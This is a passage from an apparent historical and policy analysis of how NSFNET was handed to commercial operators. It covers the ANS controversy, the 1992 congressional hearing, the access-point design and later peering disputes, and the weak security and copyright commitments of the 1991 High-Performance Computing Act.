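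NSF also argued in its defense that it had never handed the backbone to ANS. In *More on minor correction to Bill Schrader's posting*, Wolff (1991) wrote that the cooperative agreement "was, is, and remains with Merit", and that NSF had only approved a subcontract, as it must for every award. This accurately describes the first part of the September letter, but the letter also gave permission to solicit commercial customers, which went beyond routine approval of a subcontract.

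### The Commercial Internet Exchange

ANS also disagreed with its competitors about how networks should pay each other. Each member of the Commercial Internet Exchange (CIX) paid the same fixed fee to exchange traffic with the others. ANS preferred to charge for commercial traffic by the packet and share some of the proceeds with the regional networks. By March 1992 CIX had seven members, including US Sprint and two European networks, and a customer of any of them could reach more than 3,000 commercial firms.

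In late 1991 CIX asked ANS to connect, and ANS refused the standard terms. Kesan and Shah consider the refusal rational, because connecting would have ended ANS's monopoly on commercial access to NSFNET. That December, *Access Providers* (*Communications Week*, 1991) warned that any such advantage could raise prices and prevent some users from communicating with others.

ANS could reasonably defend its position by citing NSF's terms. Under the May 1991 email, ANS had to recover at least the average cost of commercial use that crossed the NSF-sponsored gateways. That would have been hard if CIX members could send unlimited traffic through ANS for a flat fee. The condition was meant to protect the public subsidy, but it may also have made it easier for ANS to resist open interconnection.

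ANS connected to CIX in June 1992 for a "provisional period" and agreed to carry all traffic between CIX and ANS CO+RE's sites. In February 1994 ANS CO+RE announced that it would formally join CIX, which, according to Kesan and Shah, gave its competitors commercial access to NSFNET. They conclude that ANS impeded competition for almost four years, counting from the company's origins in 1990. The period was about two and a half years if measured from ANS CO+RE's first commercial customer.

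### The hearing of March 12, 1992

Complaints from commercial providers led the House Subcommittee on Science to hold a hearing on how NSF managed the network. Schrader had already compared the arrangement to giving "a federal park to K-mart". He told the subcommittee that NSF had given its contractor a monopoly and then failed to supervise it.

Schrader's most detailed complaint was about conflicts of interest. Merit subcontracted all its backbone duties to ANS, which hired Merit to do some or all of the technical work. Douglas Van Houweling negotiated the subcontract as chairman of Merit while becoming chairman of ANS, and he later also chaired ANS CO+RE. Schrader argued that when something broke, nobody was independent enough of the others to withhold payment. Three ANS directors, including one from IBM and one from MCI, also sat on the committee that advised federal agencies on networking,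 while no private provider had a seat.

The division between the nonprofit and its subsidiary was also unclear. Schrader said an ANS salesperson did not know until after a sale whether to charge the time and travel to ANS or to ANS CO+RE. This affected public money because NSF's conditions depended on ANS CO+RE's costs.

Schrader was a competitor who stood to gain if ANS lost its privilege. Mitchell Kapor, the chairman of CIX, spoke for the same industry but was milder. He called the arrangements "well-intentioned" and said NSF could not have known how the commercial market would develop. Still, he wanted NSF to bring a quick but orderly end to the arrangement under which ANS served NSF and sold access over the same facility. Schrader proposed letting ANS choose between serving only NSF until its contract ended and selling on the open market without the contract after November 1992.

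Wolff acknowledged at the hearing that ANS was in "an especially sensitive position" because NSF was indirectly one of its customers. NSF had therefore arranged with Merit to monitor service and make sure private customers' traffic did not harm NSFNET. The arrangement protected researchers but did not help competitors who could not sell the same access.

Van Houweling, who represented Merit at the hearing, said the partners had formed ANS to give the backbone a stable national organization, begin privatizing it, and connect commercial providers with universities. In his view, ANS CO+RE had "blazed the trail" for commercial traffic across much of the internet. He also said the government had transferred no assets to ANS, which owned its hardware and leased its circuits.

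This answers the charge that NSF gave away equipment, but ANS had received something else of value, permission to sell companies a route to the colleges and universities on NSFNET, which numbered more than 600 by 1992. ANS also started with a large guaranteed income, since the government was its only customer at first and provided its $9.3 million in operating revenue.

Other witnesses defended NSF. Eric Hood, who spoke for the regional networks' association, said NSF had done an exemplary job of connecting researchers and educators. Michael Roberts of EDUCOM, which represented universities on computing matters, said a federal agency had no duty to guarantee private companies entry to a market. Research users were generally well served, and many cared less than PSI did about who else could sell access.

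### Who paid for the T3 upgrade

Merit's 1987 proposal included an option for T3 service after 1990. Van Houweling testified that NSF exercised the option because traffic was about to overwhelm the T1 network, new applications needed more capacity, federal plans called for the upgrade, and the partners wanted to stay at the forefront of the technology. According to Schrader, NSF's payments rose from $4 million to $10 million a year. Wolff presented the doubling of NSF's five-year commitment as a bargain, given the growth in traffic.

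Van Houweling told the subcommittee that Merit and its partners had contributed more than four dollars for every dollar NSF spent on the backbone. Bob Traxler, a congressman from Michigan who chaired the subcommittee that set NSF's budget, repeated the ratio. At that ratio, they would have contributed more than $112 million against NSF's $28 million commitment. The discounts, equipment and state money that Kesan and Shah list for the original bid come to only about $20 million. IBM and MCI later gave ANS grants and more equipment, but Van Houweling did not itemize enough of the contributions to explain the difference.

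Kesan and Shah report that ANS often said it contributed twice as much as NSF. Gordon Cook, an independent reporter who followed the network closely, examined ANS's tax filings and found that, on the reading most favorable to ANS, it had contributed 4 percent more than the federal government. On a stricter reading, it had made a profit on NSFNET. In *A reply to Steve Wolff re innuendo and policy* (1993), Cook wrote that he had found virtually no cost sharing by IBM unless one counted routers that the company had to develop anyway.

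The two sides were partly measuring different things. Van Houweling counted contributions from Merit and all its partners, whereas Cook used ANS's own accounts. They also disagreed about what IBM's equipment was worth. Schrader said that IBM had valued its T1 equipment at about $100,000 per site, although commercial routers would have cost $25,000. If so, IBM could report a contribution four times what NSF would have saved by not buying routers elsewhere.

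The T3 equipment worked badly at first, which put its value in doubt. Schrader testified that NSF had paid in full for fifteen months while fewer than half the T3 sites were operational beyond testing, and that the arrangement contained no penalty for this. IBM and MCI clearly contributed, and NSF would probably have paid more cash without them. But the four-to-one ratio looks too high to accept without an itemized account, and Cook's harshest estimate assigns almost no value to IBM equipment and engineering that the backbone used.

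### What the inspector general found

After the hearing, Congress asked NSF's inspector general, the office that audits and investigates the agency, to review how NSF had managed the network. According to Kesan and Shah, the report, released in April 1993, found no evidence that NSF was wrong to commercialize the backbone. Commercial use was consistent with NSF's policy of connecting more people for the benefit of researchers and educators.

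The inspector general was much more critical of how NSF had made the decision, writing that the agency "should have affirmatively announced" that ANS could sell commercial access. NSF had kept so few records of its reasons that investigators had to reconstruct them through interviews two years later. They also found no sign that outside experts, Wolff's superiors or the National Science Board, which oversees NSF, had reviewed the decision. The inspector general said these gaps reduced the office's confidence in the decision.

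The two findings are consistent. Letting paying customers onto the backbone was a reasonable policy, but that does not explain why NSF authorized only one seller, or why that seller should have been a subcontractor of NSF's own contractor. A public review in 1990 would probably have raised both questions while NSF could still have offered PSI and UUNET the same terms.

The inspector general also treated Merit's subcontract with ANS as a sub-cooperative agreement. Brock Meeks, a reporter at *Communications Daily*, said in January 1994 that he had questioned this interpretation. Cook thought cooperative agreements were part of the problem because recipients could spend public money without the performance measures found in most government contracts. Cook also thought that by 1993 the technology was commercial and no longer needed such a flexible arrangement.

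NSF accepted the report's conclusions and recommendations. It had already begun to consult more widely, and the new design with several competing backbones attracted more than 240 pages of public comments. Kesan and Shah found much less controversy over NSF's later decisions.

### What became of the conditions

NSF had changed the conditions between the letter of September 1990 and the email of May 1991. The table compares the two versions.

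| Subject | Letter, September 1990 | Email, May 1991 | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Commercial users pay at least the full average cost of connection, added traffic and support | ANS recovers at least the average cost of commercial use crossing NSF-sponsored gateways | By January 1994 NSF had no data on how ANS worked out its costs |
| Use of the money | ANS spends the payments on improving the network | ANS puts any surplus, after costs and tax, into a pool that a committee distributes | The committee reported in late 1993; Cook heard that the pool was very small |
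| Service to NSF | Commercial use must not diminish it | Commercial use must not diminish it | NSF named speed tests as the measure |

The cost condition was stricter than it may sound, because a user who pays average cost pays a share of the lines and switches, while carrying one more packet on a network with spare capacity costs almost nothing. The amount commercial customers owed depended on which costs ANS counted. If they had accounted for a tenth of the traffic in 1990, their share of the backbone's full annual cost of about $10 million would have been $1 million. Excluding IBM's and MCI's contributions from the cost, their share would have been roughly $300,000. Schrader asked at the hearing whether ANS CO+RE's costs included the circuits that MCI donated and the depreciation of IBM's equipment. Cook learned from NSF's reply to his December 1993 records request that NSF could not have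 answered from its own files.

The condition on spending became weaker in 1991. The letter required ANS to use the payments to enhance the network. The email covered only what remained after costs and tax, so ANS could comply and still contribute nothing. A resource allocation committee, with members from the regional networks, other network organizations, NSF and ANS, was to distribute the surplus to build national and regional infrastructure. Van Houweling, however, told Congress that the surplus went back to ANS for reinvestment in the network, and did not mention the committee.

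The committee eventually produced a report. In *A Report of the Resource Allocation Committee*, Cook (1993) wrote that he had heard the pool probably held less than $200,000 after three years, while NSF had paid about $30 million for ANS's services through Merit. The figure is secondhand, and ANS may have done better than the balance suggests if it spent money directly on the network. But if the figure is right, the pool would have given each of the 25 or so regional networks $8,000 at most. ANS had presented the pool as a reason for regional networks to accept its terms, but the pool was never likely to pay for much while so few of them signed.

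The service condition was the only one for which NSF could name a measure. NSF told Cook that checking compliance meant measuring file transfer speeds and round-trip echo times, or how long a test message takes to cross the network and return. These tests could show that the backbone was slow, but not whether commercial customers had caused the delay. Critics mostly blamed poor service on IBM's equipment, and I have seen no evidence that commercial traffic slowed researchers' work. The condition may well have been met, but NSF described the test to Cook without giving any results.

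NSF could have asked for better evidence. It was still paying for the backbone, and it met regularly with Merit and ANS. According to Cook, it had also just extended Merit's agreement again, with 20 percent more money. NSF could have made the extension depend on seeing ANS's accounts. Instead, it told Cook that the inspector general had said an audit of Merit could wait until the agreement ended. It referred him to ANS to explain how the company had used commercial payments.

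In 1995 ANS sold its network business to America Online, a consumer online service, for about $35 million. The nonprofit kept the proceeds and turned to educational programs. Neither the 1990 letter nor the 1991 email specified what should happen to the commercial rights, or to the pool, if ANS sold the network.

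## Openness after the handover: interconnection between private networks

Openness on NSFNET covered three things. Open technical standards let any manufacturer build equipment for the network. Open access let people use it without belonging to a select group. Open terms for rival networks let a new carrier exchange traffic with established carriers on the same terms they gave each other.

The standards stayed open after 1995, and access for users widened because commercial backbones took anyone who could pay, whatever their traffic was for. But companies now set the terms of interconnection in private contracts, which they negotiated one at a time and usually kept secret. NSF had never written rules for those terms. It set up places where networks could exchange traffic and let them decide which other networks to connect with.

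### The design of 1993

In *NSFNET Backbone recompetition* (June 1992), Wolff invited comments on a draft of the new design. NSF issued the final call for bids, *Network Access Point Manager, Routing Arbiter, Regional Network Providers*, in May 1993. It divided the support for NSFNET into four projects, at an expected cost of about $18 million a year.

Network access points were the core of the design. Each was a fast switch or local network where separately owned backbones could exchange traffic. NSF gave priority to sites in California, Chicago and New York. The manager of an access point had to propose fees for NSF's approval, set reliability and security standards, and collect traffic statistics.

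A routing arbiter would help networks find paths for their traffic. It would keep a public database of which networks could reach which addresses, and run servers that turned this information into routing instructions. Networks had to help update the database but did not have to use it. Under the 1987 agreement, the Merit consortium had both run the backbone and controlled routing on it. NSF now barred the arbiter from also running the new research backbone.

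That backbone was the very high speed Backbone Network Service (vBNS). It had to link five supercomputer centers to the access points and run at at least 155 million bits per second, over three times the speed of T3. NSF reserved its own share for research and education, and the operator had to count other customers' traffic separately. NSF had not asked for such a count in its 1990 letter to ANS.

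Regional networks could apply for the four-year grants, which shrank over time. Each grant went toward one connection, either to a commercial backbone or directly to an access point.

NSF did not ask for bids from the commercial backbones that would carry ordinary traffic, because it expected their customers to pay for them. It therefore had no agreements with these companies through which to impose duties. It influenced them through the regional networks, which could spend the subsidy only on a carrier that connected to all the priority access points. Goldstein (2009), in *re A Ridiculous Failure of Critical Infrastructure*, recalled from his time at NSF that this condition was meant to let all the supported institutions reach one another.

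Kesan and Shah write that NSF required the large backbones to connect to every access point. But this was a condition of the subsidy to the backbones' customers, so it applied only to carriers that wanted those customers, and it ended with the subsidy. In September 1994 Wolff told network operators that they did not have to connect to all the access points to reach American universities: "Probably not even one, if you prefer."

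Suppose the company lawyers' employer bought its connection from PSI, and Lexis bought its from MCI. Under the new design, the lawyers' Lexis search could cross from PSI's network to MCI's through the switch at an access point, whatever the search was for. But this worked only if PSI and MCI had agreed to exchange traffic, directly or through another carrier.

The call for bids required networks attached to an access point to run at T1 speed or faster, pay the fees and share routing information. In an early summary of the plan, Stephen Gould told a mailing list that anyone with certain minimum qualifications could connect to any access point. But the call did not require the attached networks to accept one another's packets.

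### The warnings of 1992

Mitchell Kapor of CIX told NSF about this gap in early 1991, before it issued the final version. Kapor, who had also co-founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an online civil liberties group, suggested three ways to make backbones interconnect: NSF could require it by contract, a regulator such as the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) could order it, or the companies could sign binding agreements among themselves.

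In July 1992 the EFF brought NSF staff together with likely bidders and others the plan would affect. Blau (1992), in *Getting a Handle On the Future of NSFNET*, reported that participants still disagreed after nearly six hours about what an access point was. He also listed matters on which NSF was "intentionally silent", including how it would judge bids and how managers would set prices. The EFF's formal comments, which Kesan and Shah quote, asked for interconnection policies that would give all providers "a level playing field".

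NASA was more concerned about performance. Milo Medin, a manager in the agency's network office, wanted NSF to state explicit requirements for the access points and wrote that omitting these requirements would be "sheer negligence". Brian Kahin complained of NSF's "growing reluctance" to admit that it was shaping an infrastructure broader than a research network.

Others thought NSF was already doing too much. A representative of the telephone company US West objected that NSF was conducting industrial policy. EDUCOM (1992) pointed out that the proposed funds were very limited and that people increasingly, and mistakenly, expected the NSFNET program to meet much broader goals. This was a fair defense, because NSF's job was to support research and it had neither the staff nor the legal powers of a telecommunications regulator.

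NSF revised the plan after receiving the comments. The table compares the final version with the draft, NSF's *Request For Public Comment* (1992).

| Subject | Draft, 1992 | Final version, 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of an access point | At least 100 million bits per second | "Commensurate" with the speeds of attached networks |
| Fees | Set by the manager and NSF to cover expenses | "Fair and equitable", proposed by the manager and approved by NSF |
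| Who could manage an access point | Not the vBNS operator | Anyone, including the vBNS operator |
| Who handled routing | The manager of the access points | An arbiter, which could not be the vBNS operator |
| Duty to exchange traffic | None | None |

The changes to fees and routing addressed complaints from the EFF's meeting. The change to speed went against Medin's request, since it replaced the draft's only number for an access point with the word "commensurate". Kesan and Shah's conclusion that NSF set no performance requirements is too strong. NSF planned to assess the managers every year and have outsiders review them after eighteen months, so it could have decided what counted as "commensurate" for as long as it was paying.

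NSF had learned from the dispute over ANS to separate routing from the research backbone, but it still allowed a company with its own backbone to manage an access point where its competitors connected. Sprint ran the New York access point. MFS, a telecommunications company that WorldCom later bought, ran the one in Washington.

By September 1994 smaller providers were worried, and one complained on the network operators' mailing list that the plan would "squeeze out the small US players" by making them pay large telephone companies for access. Medin (1994) replied that the aim was to move from a single core backbone to several providers "without breaking anything". NSF achieved that aim in April 1995, but this did not settle what small providers would pay afterwards.

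### Congestion and the end of free exchange

Networks exchange traffic mainly by peering or by buying transit. When two networks peer, each accepts traffic from the other that is bound for its own customers, traditionally without payment. If PSI peers with MCI and MCI peers with Sprint, MCI will not pass PSI's traffic on to Sprint. With transit, a network pays another to carry its traffic to and from the whole internet. A small network that others refuse to peer with can still reach everyone if it can afford transit.

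At first most peering took place at the access points, where a network could exchange traffic with many others over one connection. Traffic soon exceeded the switches' capacity. Intermedia, an internet provider, said that the Washington access point at one time lost up to 20 percent of its packets, which the senders had to resend. In 1999 InterNAP put losses at public access points at 10 to 40 percent, but it was selling a service that avoided them.

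The large backbones increasingly connected to each other directly. In *The Digital Handshake*, a 2003 article based on a paper for the FCC, Kende argues that this often made sense even without congestion. Two carriers with customers in the same city could exchange traffic there instead of sending it to a distant access point. Before Rome had an exchange, for example, carriers often sent traffic between users in Italy to the United States to be exchanged.

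Kesan and Shah emphasize the effect on companies that still relied on the public access points. The large carriers had their own links, so they had little reason to expand their connections to those points. By 2000 Sprint's backbone ran at 2.5 billion bits per second, about 55 times the speed of the fastest connection at the access point it managed, which ran at 45 million. WorldCom had begun to charge smaller networks up to tens of thousands of dollars to keep equipment at an access point it managed.

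How much traffic this affected is unclear. InterNAP estimated that about 70 percent of transmissions passed through public access points at peak hours. An executive at SAVVIS, another backbone company, estimated in 1998 that the large carriers and others exchanged 80 percent of traffic privately. The two figures can hardly both be right if they measure the same thing. SAVVIS also sold a service that bypassed the access points.

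Goldstein recalled that universities were also dissatisfied with congestion and insufficient capacity on the commercial networks, so they formed Internet2 to acquire their own private backbone. He was writing from memory, but his account suggests that open access to the commercial internet did not guarantee researchers the service they were used to.

In May 1997 UUNET announced that it would stop peering for free with much smaller networks. Its chief executive, John Sidgmore, said that internet providers had once been about the same size and had used each other's lines about equally, but that this was no longer true. Networks that did not qualify could buy transit, starting at $2,000 a month for a T1 connection. Other large backbones followed UUNET. Kende notes that nondisclosure agreements made it hard to know how many small networks lost free peering.

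The agreements also kept small networks from comparing prices. A network could not easily find out whether a competitor of the same size peered for free. Large carriers could also end some arrangements at short notice. Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the FCC, tried to bring the largest companies together to discuss the matter, but none would come. Exodus, which hosted websites, made a similar attempt in 1999 and also failed.

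### Five large companies

Kesan and Shah report that five companies controlled 80 percent of the internet's backbone in 2000: MCI WorldCom, Sprint, AT&T, Genuity, and Cable & Wireless. They blame this concentration on the lack of an interconnection rule. Customers prefer a network that reaches more people, so a large network that gives small ones poor connections can take their customers and grow larger still.

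Their account of 1995 makes the explanation less convincing. UUNET, ANS, Sprint, BBN and MCI were already the five leading backbones that year, and nearly all the regional networks chose MCI or Sprint when they left NSFNET. UUNET did not change its policy until two years later, so the refusals did not create the concentrated market, though they may have helped preserve it.

Much of the change between the two lists came from acquisitions. WorldCom bought UUNET and ANS, GTE bought BBN and renamed it Genuity, and Cable & Wireless bought MCI's internet business. AT&T, the newcomer, had its own fiber but also bought IBM's network and CERFnet, which supports Kesan and Shah's remark that the only way to become a large backbone was to buy one.

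### The case that the market was competitive

Kende counts the market differently, citing a trade directory that listed 42 national backbones in 1999, each with hubs in at least five states and connections on both coasts. Four companies had built or were building new national fiber networks and sold capacity to others. He thinks a small backbone could start by buying transit, win customers, and eventually grow large enough to peer.

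Kende accepts an industry estimate that only about five of the 42 national backbones were so well connected that they never had to buy transit. The others bought at least some, so their ability to compete depended on the price of transit.

Kende gives two reasons why the price of transit should have stayed reasonable. The large backbones wanted the revenue, and each new transit customer strengthened a backbone's position in negotiations with the others. He adds that SAVVIS relied entirely on transit in 1997 and ranked first in an independent test of quality. Kesan and Shah object that Kende's paper for the FCC never showed that the industry was competitive. Their objection is fair, since the contracts were secret and he had to rely on public information.

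The prices that became public are ambiguous. Kesan and Shah report that UUNET charged $875 per megabit in 2000, twice as much as smaller backbones. They consider the difference excessive, though they accept that UUNET's better performance might justify part of it. But UUNET's starting price for a T1 line in 1997 works out to about $1,300 per megabit, so even the largest carrier seems to have cut its price by roughly a third in three years. This comparison is rough because larger connections usually cost less per megabit.

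Prices fell much further after 2000. By the early 2010s, large buyers in the United States paid a few dollars a month per megabit, down from hundreds. Cheaper equipment and a glut of fiber explain much of this decline. But companies with firm control of the market would have kept more of the savings, so the long decline is the best evidence against the view that a few backbones had gained permanent control.

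Governments also intervened when companies tried to merge. In 1998 US and European authorities made MCI sell its internet business before allowing it to merge with WorldCom. In 2000 they moved to block MCI WorldCom from buying Sprint. Kende's argument depends on such enforcement. He concedes that a single dominant backbone provider could refuse to connect to rivals, overcharge them, or let its links to them deteriorate one rival at a time, and that regulation might then be necessary.

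Kende agrees with Kesan and Shah that a network much larger than the rest can gain by cutting others off, but they disagree about five companies of roughly comparable standing. Kende thinks the five had to keep dealing with one another and competed for everyone else's business. Kesan and Shah think the five could act together against newcomers by peering freely among themselves. Merger control addressed the danger of a single dominant company, but it did not apply to a decision like UUNET's in 1997, which needed no one's approval.

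Later events support Kende's view that newcomers could break in. Level 3, a new carrier, complained in 1998 that MCI and WorldCom would not peer with it. But *The evolution of Internet interconnection from hierarchy to "Mesh"* (Besen and Israel, 2013) lists Level 3 among ten top-level backbones. The paper also describes how websites and access providers began to bypass the backbones. Between 2003 and 2007, these networks' median number of peers rose from two to ten, and by 2008 Google connected directly to at least 23 other networks.

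But Level 3's success did not make it more generous to smaller networks. In October 2005 it stopped peering with Cogent, another backbone, because it thought the traffic between them had become too uneven. Customers who relied only on Cogent could not reach customers who relied only on Level 3. The companies agreed to reconnect within the month, and Cogent accepted that it might have to pay. By late 2010 Level 3 was asking the FCC to require free peering.

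### Would an interconnection rule have changed the outcome?

Whether an interconnection rule would have helped depends on what it required. Requiring networks to peer with everyone for free would probably have made things worse. Suppose a network only on the East Coast peered there with a national backbone. When one of the smaller network's customers opened a web page stored in California, the backbone would carry the request across the country and the page back at no charge. Other companies would have had less reason to build national networks if they could use someone else's for free.

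Besen and Israel make a similar point about payments in general. They imagine a change that would cost an internet provider $1 million but save the company sending it traffic $2 million. The provider will make the change only if the other company can pay it, and a rule requiring free exchange would forbid the payment. Both are economic consultants arguing against regulation, but this argument does not count against a milder rule that allowed payment.

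A milder rule could have required large backbones to publish their interconnection terms and apply them equally to similar networks. Genuity and UUNET voluntarily published their peering criteria in 2000 and 2001. UUNET required a US network to exchange at least 150 million bits per second with it. Kende admits that a small network might be unable to qualify because it needed peering to attract the customers who would generate that traffic. If large backbones had been required to publish their terms from 1997, small networks could have compared offers and challenged unequal treatment.

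The easiest step for NSF would have been to set a stronger standard for the access points. The draft's minimum of 100 million bits per second would have been out of date by 2000. Given the gap between Sprint's backbone and its access point, the vaguer word "commensurate" would have required more by then, if anyone had still been enforcing it. NSF set no performance requirements when it ended its sponsorship and handed over the access points.

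An equal-terms rule would probably have lowered costs and improved service for small networks in the late 1990s. I doubt it would have greatly reduced the number or size of the leading companies, because the market was concentrated from the start and building a national network was expensive. It would also have done little to limit the acquisitions.

The rule would also have needed an enforcer other than NSF. UUNET changed its policy nine months after NSF announced it was leaving the access points, so a clause that depended on NSF's sponsorship would have ended just as small networks began to need it. Of Kapor's three options, an FCC rule had the best chance of lasting. But the FCC had left computer services largely unregulated since the 1970s and saw no need for an exception.

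### Why TCP/IP lasted

In 1993 NSF still supported TCP/IP through a contractual requirement that every network at an access point carry packets in IP, the format TCP/IP uses. Each network also had to carry CLNP, a rival format from a family of international standards that the US government wanted to promote. NSF could waive the requirement for CLNP but not the one for IP.

The requirement does not explain why TCP/IP survived. NSF could no longer enforce it at the access points after its sponsorship ended, and the large backbones were moving their traffic to private links anyway. The carriers still kept IP, and CLNP was never widely adopted despite the government's support.

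NSF counted more than 10,000 IP networks and over a million computers on the internet in 1993. A carrier that switched to an incompatible format would have cut its own customers off from all of them, so each carrier had a self-interested reason to keep TCP/IP, whatever the government wanted. Nobody owned the standard, so no company could raise its price or withdraw permission to use it.

The same preference for larger networks worked against small carriers. If UUNET stopped peering with a small network, UUNET's customers lost little, because the small network usually had to buy transit and could then reach them. The small network bore most of the cost. Open terms for rivals therefore could not be expected to last without a rule, although an open standard could.

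NSF required TCP/IP on its network in 1985, when researchers could still have chosen something else. The mandate mattered most in those early years. Once enough networks had adopted the standard, the disadvantages of leaving it kept them using it, as NSF's rule had before. Besen and Israel quote a US official who said in 2011 that governments had not mandated the internet's technical standards, but that statement overlooks NSF's decision.

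That protection covered basic packet exchange, but not every new service. By 2001 MCI WorldCom was guaranteeing performance only for traffic that stayed on its own backbone. Kende, like Kesan and Shah, thought companies might also offer faster or more reliable services, such as video conferencing, only within their own networks, even though all the networks would still use TCP/IP.

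## Security and public-service commitments in the transition

In November 1987, before Merit's T1 backbone opened, the White House science office promised security for the national research network. In a strategy quoted by Kesan and Shah, the office wrote that a significant part of the work would be creating "mechanisms to enhance the security of the connected computing systems" and to protect the networks themselves. A year later a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that copied itself across thousands of internet computers. The office's 1989 plan again listed security as an important issue, "to ensure privacy and trustworthiness".

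Neither passage named anyone responsible for the work. These promises are the closest thing to a safety condition in NSFNET's history, so they are worth tracing to the point where private companies took over.

### From the 1991 Act to the call for bids

Congress wrote the promises into law in the *High-Performance Computing Act of 1991*, a revised version of Gore's bill. The Act established NREN, the planned successor to NSFNET, and required it to operate so that laws on security, copyright and access to databases would continue to apply. It also required accounting mechanisms for charging users for copyrighted material and, where feasible, for their use of the network.

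In a paper for a 1993 workshop at Harvard, Jerry Linn of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) pointed out that the High-Performance Computing Act of 1991 never defined who owned or operated the National Research and Education Network (NREN). That left no identified party to sue or fine if the network did not comply, and Linn called the Act's copyright provisions "unenforceable requirements".

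Congress was more specific about the government's own computers. It directed the agencies in the program to write and carry out security plans, and told NIST to propose standards for protecting sensitive information in federal systems. It gave private carriers no comparable instructions. It mainly asked for advice on users' privacy, giving the science office a year to report on suitable policies.

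The table traces each commitment through that report, which the office sent to Congress in December 1992, and through NSF's May 1993 call for bids.

| Subject | 1991 Act | December 1992 report | 1993 call for bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Security laws must keep applying to the network; agencies must have security plans | A committee of agencies has a draft policy | Managers of the access points write their own standards |
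| Users' privacy | The science office must recommend policies | Existing privacy laws help, but may need updating | Nothing |
| Copyright | Copyright law must keep applying to the network | No date for technical measures | Nothing |
| Charging | The network must allow charges for copyrighted material | Companies bill their own customers | Some operators count traffic, but not use of copyrighted material |
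| Connecting colleges and libraries | NSF must help those that cannot connect with private help | A hundred or more new institutions a year, but no money specifically for libraries | Shrinking grants for regional networks' connections |

In *The National Research and Education Network Program* (1992), the Office of Science and Technology Policy reasoned that fast data networks were not inherently different from telephone networks, so the rules for telephone companies might suit them too. Those rules did not make a company responsible for copyright violations over its lines. The office promised workshops and further technical work, but scheduled no copyright protection because the people involved had not reached a consensus.

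The agencies had already given up on building a charging system. Kesan and Shah quote the agencies' May 1992 plan, which said that NREN would use whatever accounting technology became available and "will not attempt to develop NREN specific technologies". This was sensible. Lexis knew which law firm was running a search and could bill the firm without the network's help. If a lawyer then emailed the result to a friend, counting packets would not have shown that the message contained copyrighted text.

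NSF required only the managers of the access points to set security standards and procedures for meeting them. It ranked these standards, together with reliability, fourth among the six criteria specific to choosing the managers, behind their fees and locations. It asked for no security standards from the research backbone, the routing arbiter or the regional networks.

NSF could penalize managers who neglected this duty, because it would use the outside review after eighteen months to decide whether to keep funding them. No other security promise came as close to binding a private operator. But the managers chose the standard, and NSF could not cut their funding after its sponsorship ended. The commercial backbones had no agreement with NSF and never had such a duty.

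### A security policy that nobody had to follow

Kesan and Shah write that the government "never seriously addressed" security during NSFNET's lifetime. They treat the Computer Emergency Response Team, which collects reports of security problems and warns users, as the main achievement of the period. Their judgment is a little harsh, because NIST and other agencies did try to write rules.

NIST paid Arthur Oldehoeft, a computer scientist at Iowa State University, to draft a security policy. The foreword to Oldehoeft (1992), *Foundations of a Security Policy for Use of the National Research and Educational Network*, says that researchers expected reliable service and some confidentiality but had no assurance of either, and that there was no written policy on which to base such assurance. Oldehoeft's draft assigned responsibilities to everyone from users to equipment vendors and network providers.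 He wrote it in abstract terms to keep it independent of any particular technology, so someone would have to turn it into detailed requirements before an operator could comply. No organization with authority over the network had endorsed it.

The Federal Networking Council, the agencies' joint committee, later approved a security policy. McNulty (1994), in *Security on the Internet*, told a House subcommittee in March 1994 that the policy assigned responsibilities to six categories of participants. But the agencies had not finished identifying the technical components it required, and their plan for testing prototypes was a first draft. McNulty, who was in charge of computer security at NIST, also said that the internet had no central management and that others outside NIST were responsible for operating it securely.

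Congress had called that hearing because intruders had been stealing passwords across the internet. They broke into badly configured computers and installed programs that recorded login details passing through the machines' network connections. The programs turned up on hundreds of systems and may have exposed thousands of accounts.

The government was better at responding to the attack than at preventing it. After the Morris program, NIST had helped form a coalition of response teams from government, universities and industry, which grew from 11 members to more than 30. McNulty credited these teams with recognizing the scale of the attack and spreading the warning quickly, but he conceded that the thefts had exploited known weaknesses. The teams could advise administrators to change passwords, but the coalition relied on trust and cooperation, and McNulty doubted that everyone would follow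 the advice.

### Who was organized?

Kesan and Shah explain the government's choices with public choice theory, which applies economic reasoning to politics. When a law benefits everyone a little, few people have reason to lobby for it, since they will benefit whether or not they help. A small group with a lot of money at stake has much more reason to organize. Publishers, broadcasters and software companies therefore pressed for copyright protection, but Kesan and Shah say no interest groups existed to press for privacy and security.

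That last claim is wrong. Kapor appeared before the House Subcommittee on Science in March 1992 both for CIX and as president of the EFF. The science office's 1992 report lists privacy and security among the concerns of the Computer Systems Policy Project, a computer industry group. It is more plausible to claim only that these groups had many other concerns and that none stood to gain as much from a security clause as publishers did from a copyright clause.

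The theory also does not easily explain what happened after 1991. Copyright owners won clauses in the Act, but the agencies put off the technical protection and declined to build the accounting system. The Act arguably provided better for security, since Congress told named agencies to write security plans but placed the copyright duty on a network with no defined owner.

Organized interests can still explain part of this, because network operators were organized as well as copyright owners. The 1992 report describes a conflict in which database companies and libraries worried about copying, while network operators, including the regional networks' association and CIX, wanted no responsibility for what their customers sent. Publishers had gotten a general statement into the law, but carrying it out would have burdened the operators, who also had a good technical argument.

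### Security in the network or at its edges

Linn argued that a packet network was the wrong place to protect copyright. Its switches read each packet's destination and pass the packet on. Inspecting the contents would slow traffic and intrude on users' privacy, but would not stop readers from redistributing an article after receiving it. Linn thought Congress had made this mistake because it was planning digital libraries at the same time and treated them as part of the network.

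Linn proposed protecting the document rather than the network. An article would travel in a digital envelope that recorded the buyer's identity and how many copies the buyer had paid to print. The reader's software would check a digital signature on the envelope and refuse to open an altered or unauthorized copy. This would work over any network, whoever owned it. Linn wanted Congress to move the legal duty of protection from the network to information providers and users.

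McNulty likewise blamed the password thefts on the computers attached to the internet, not on the internet itself. Encrypting traffic inside the network would not have helped, because the intruders' programs read messages where they were unencrypted. If passwords had worked only once, the stolen ones would have been useless. A security standard for the NSFNET backbone would therefore probably not have prevented this attack, which weakens Kesan and Shah's argument that NSF missed a unique opportunity when it redesigned the network.

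The argument does not cover every kind of attack. In February 2000 attackers took over many computers and used them to flood well-known websites with traffic. A website could secure its own machines perfectly and still go down, because it depended on the security of strangers' computers. Forged return addresses made such attacks harder to trace, and engineers had already published a way for carriers to discard packets that used them. But a carrier that adopted this method bore the cost while other companies' customers got most of the benefit, so a duty on carriers would have been useful.

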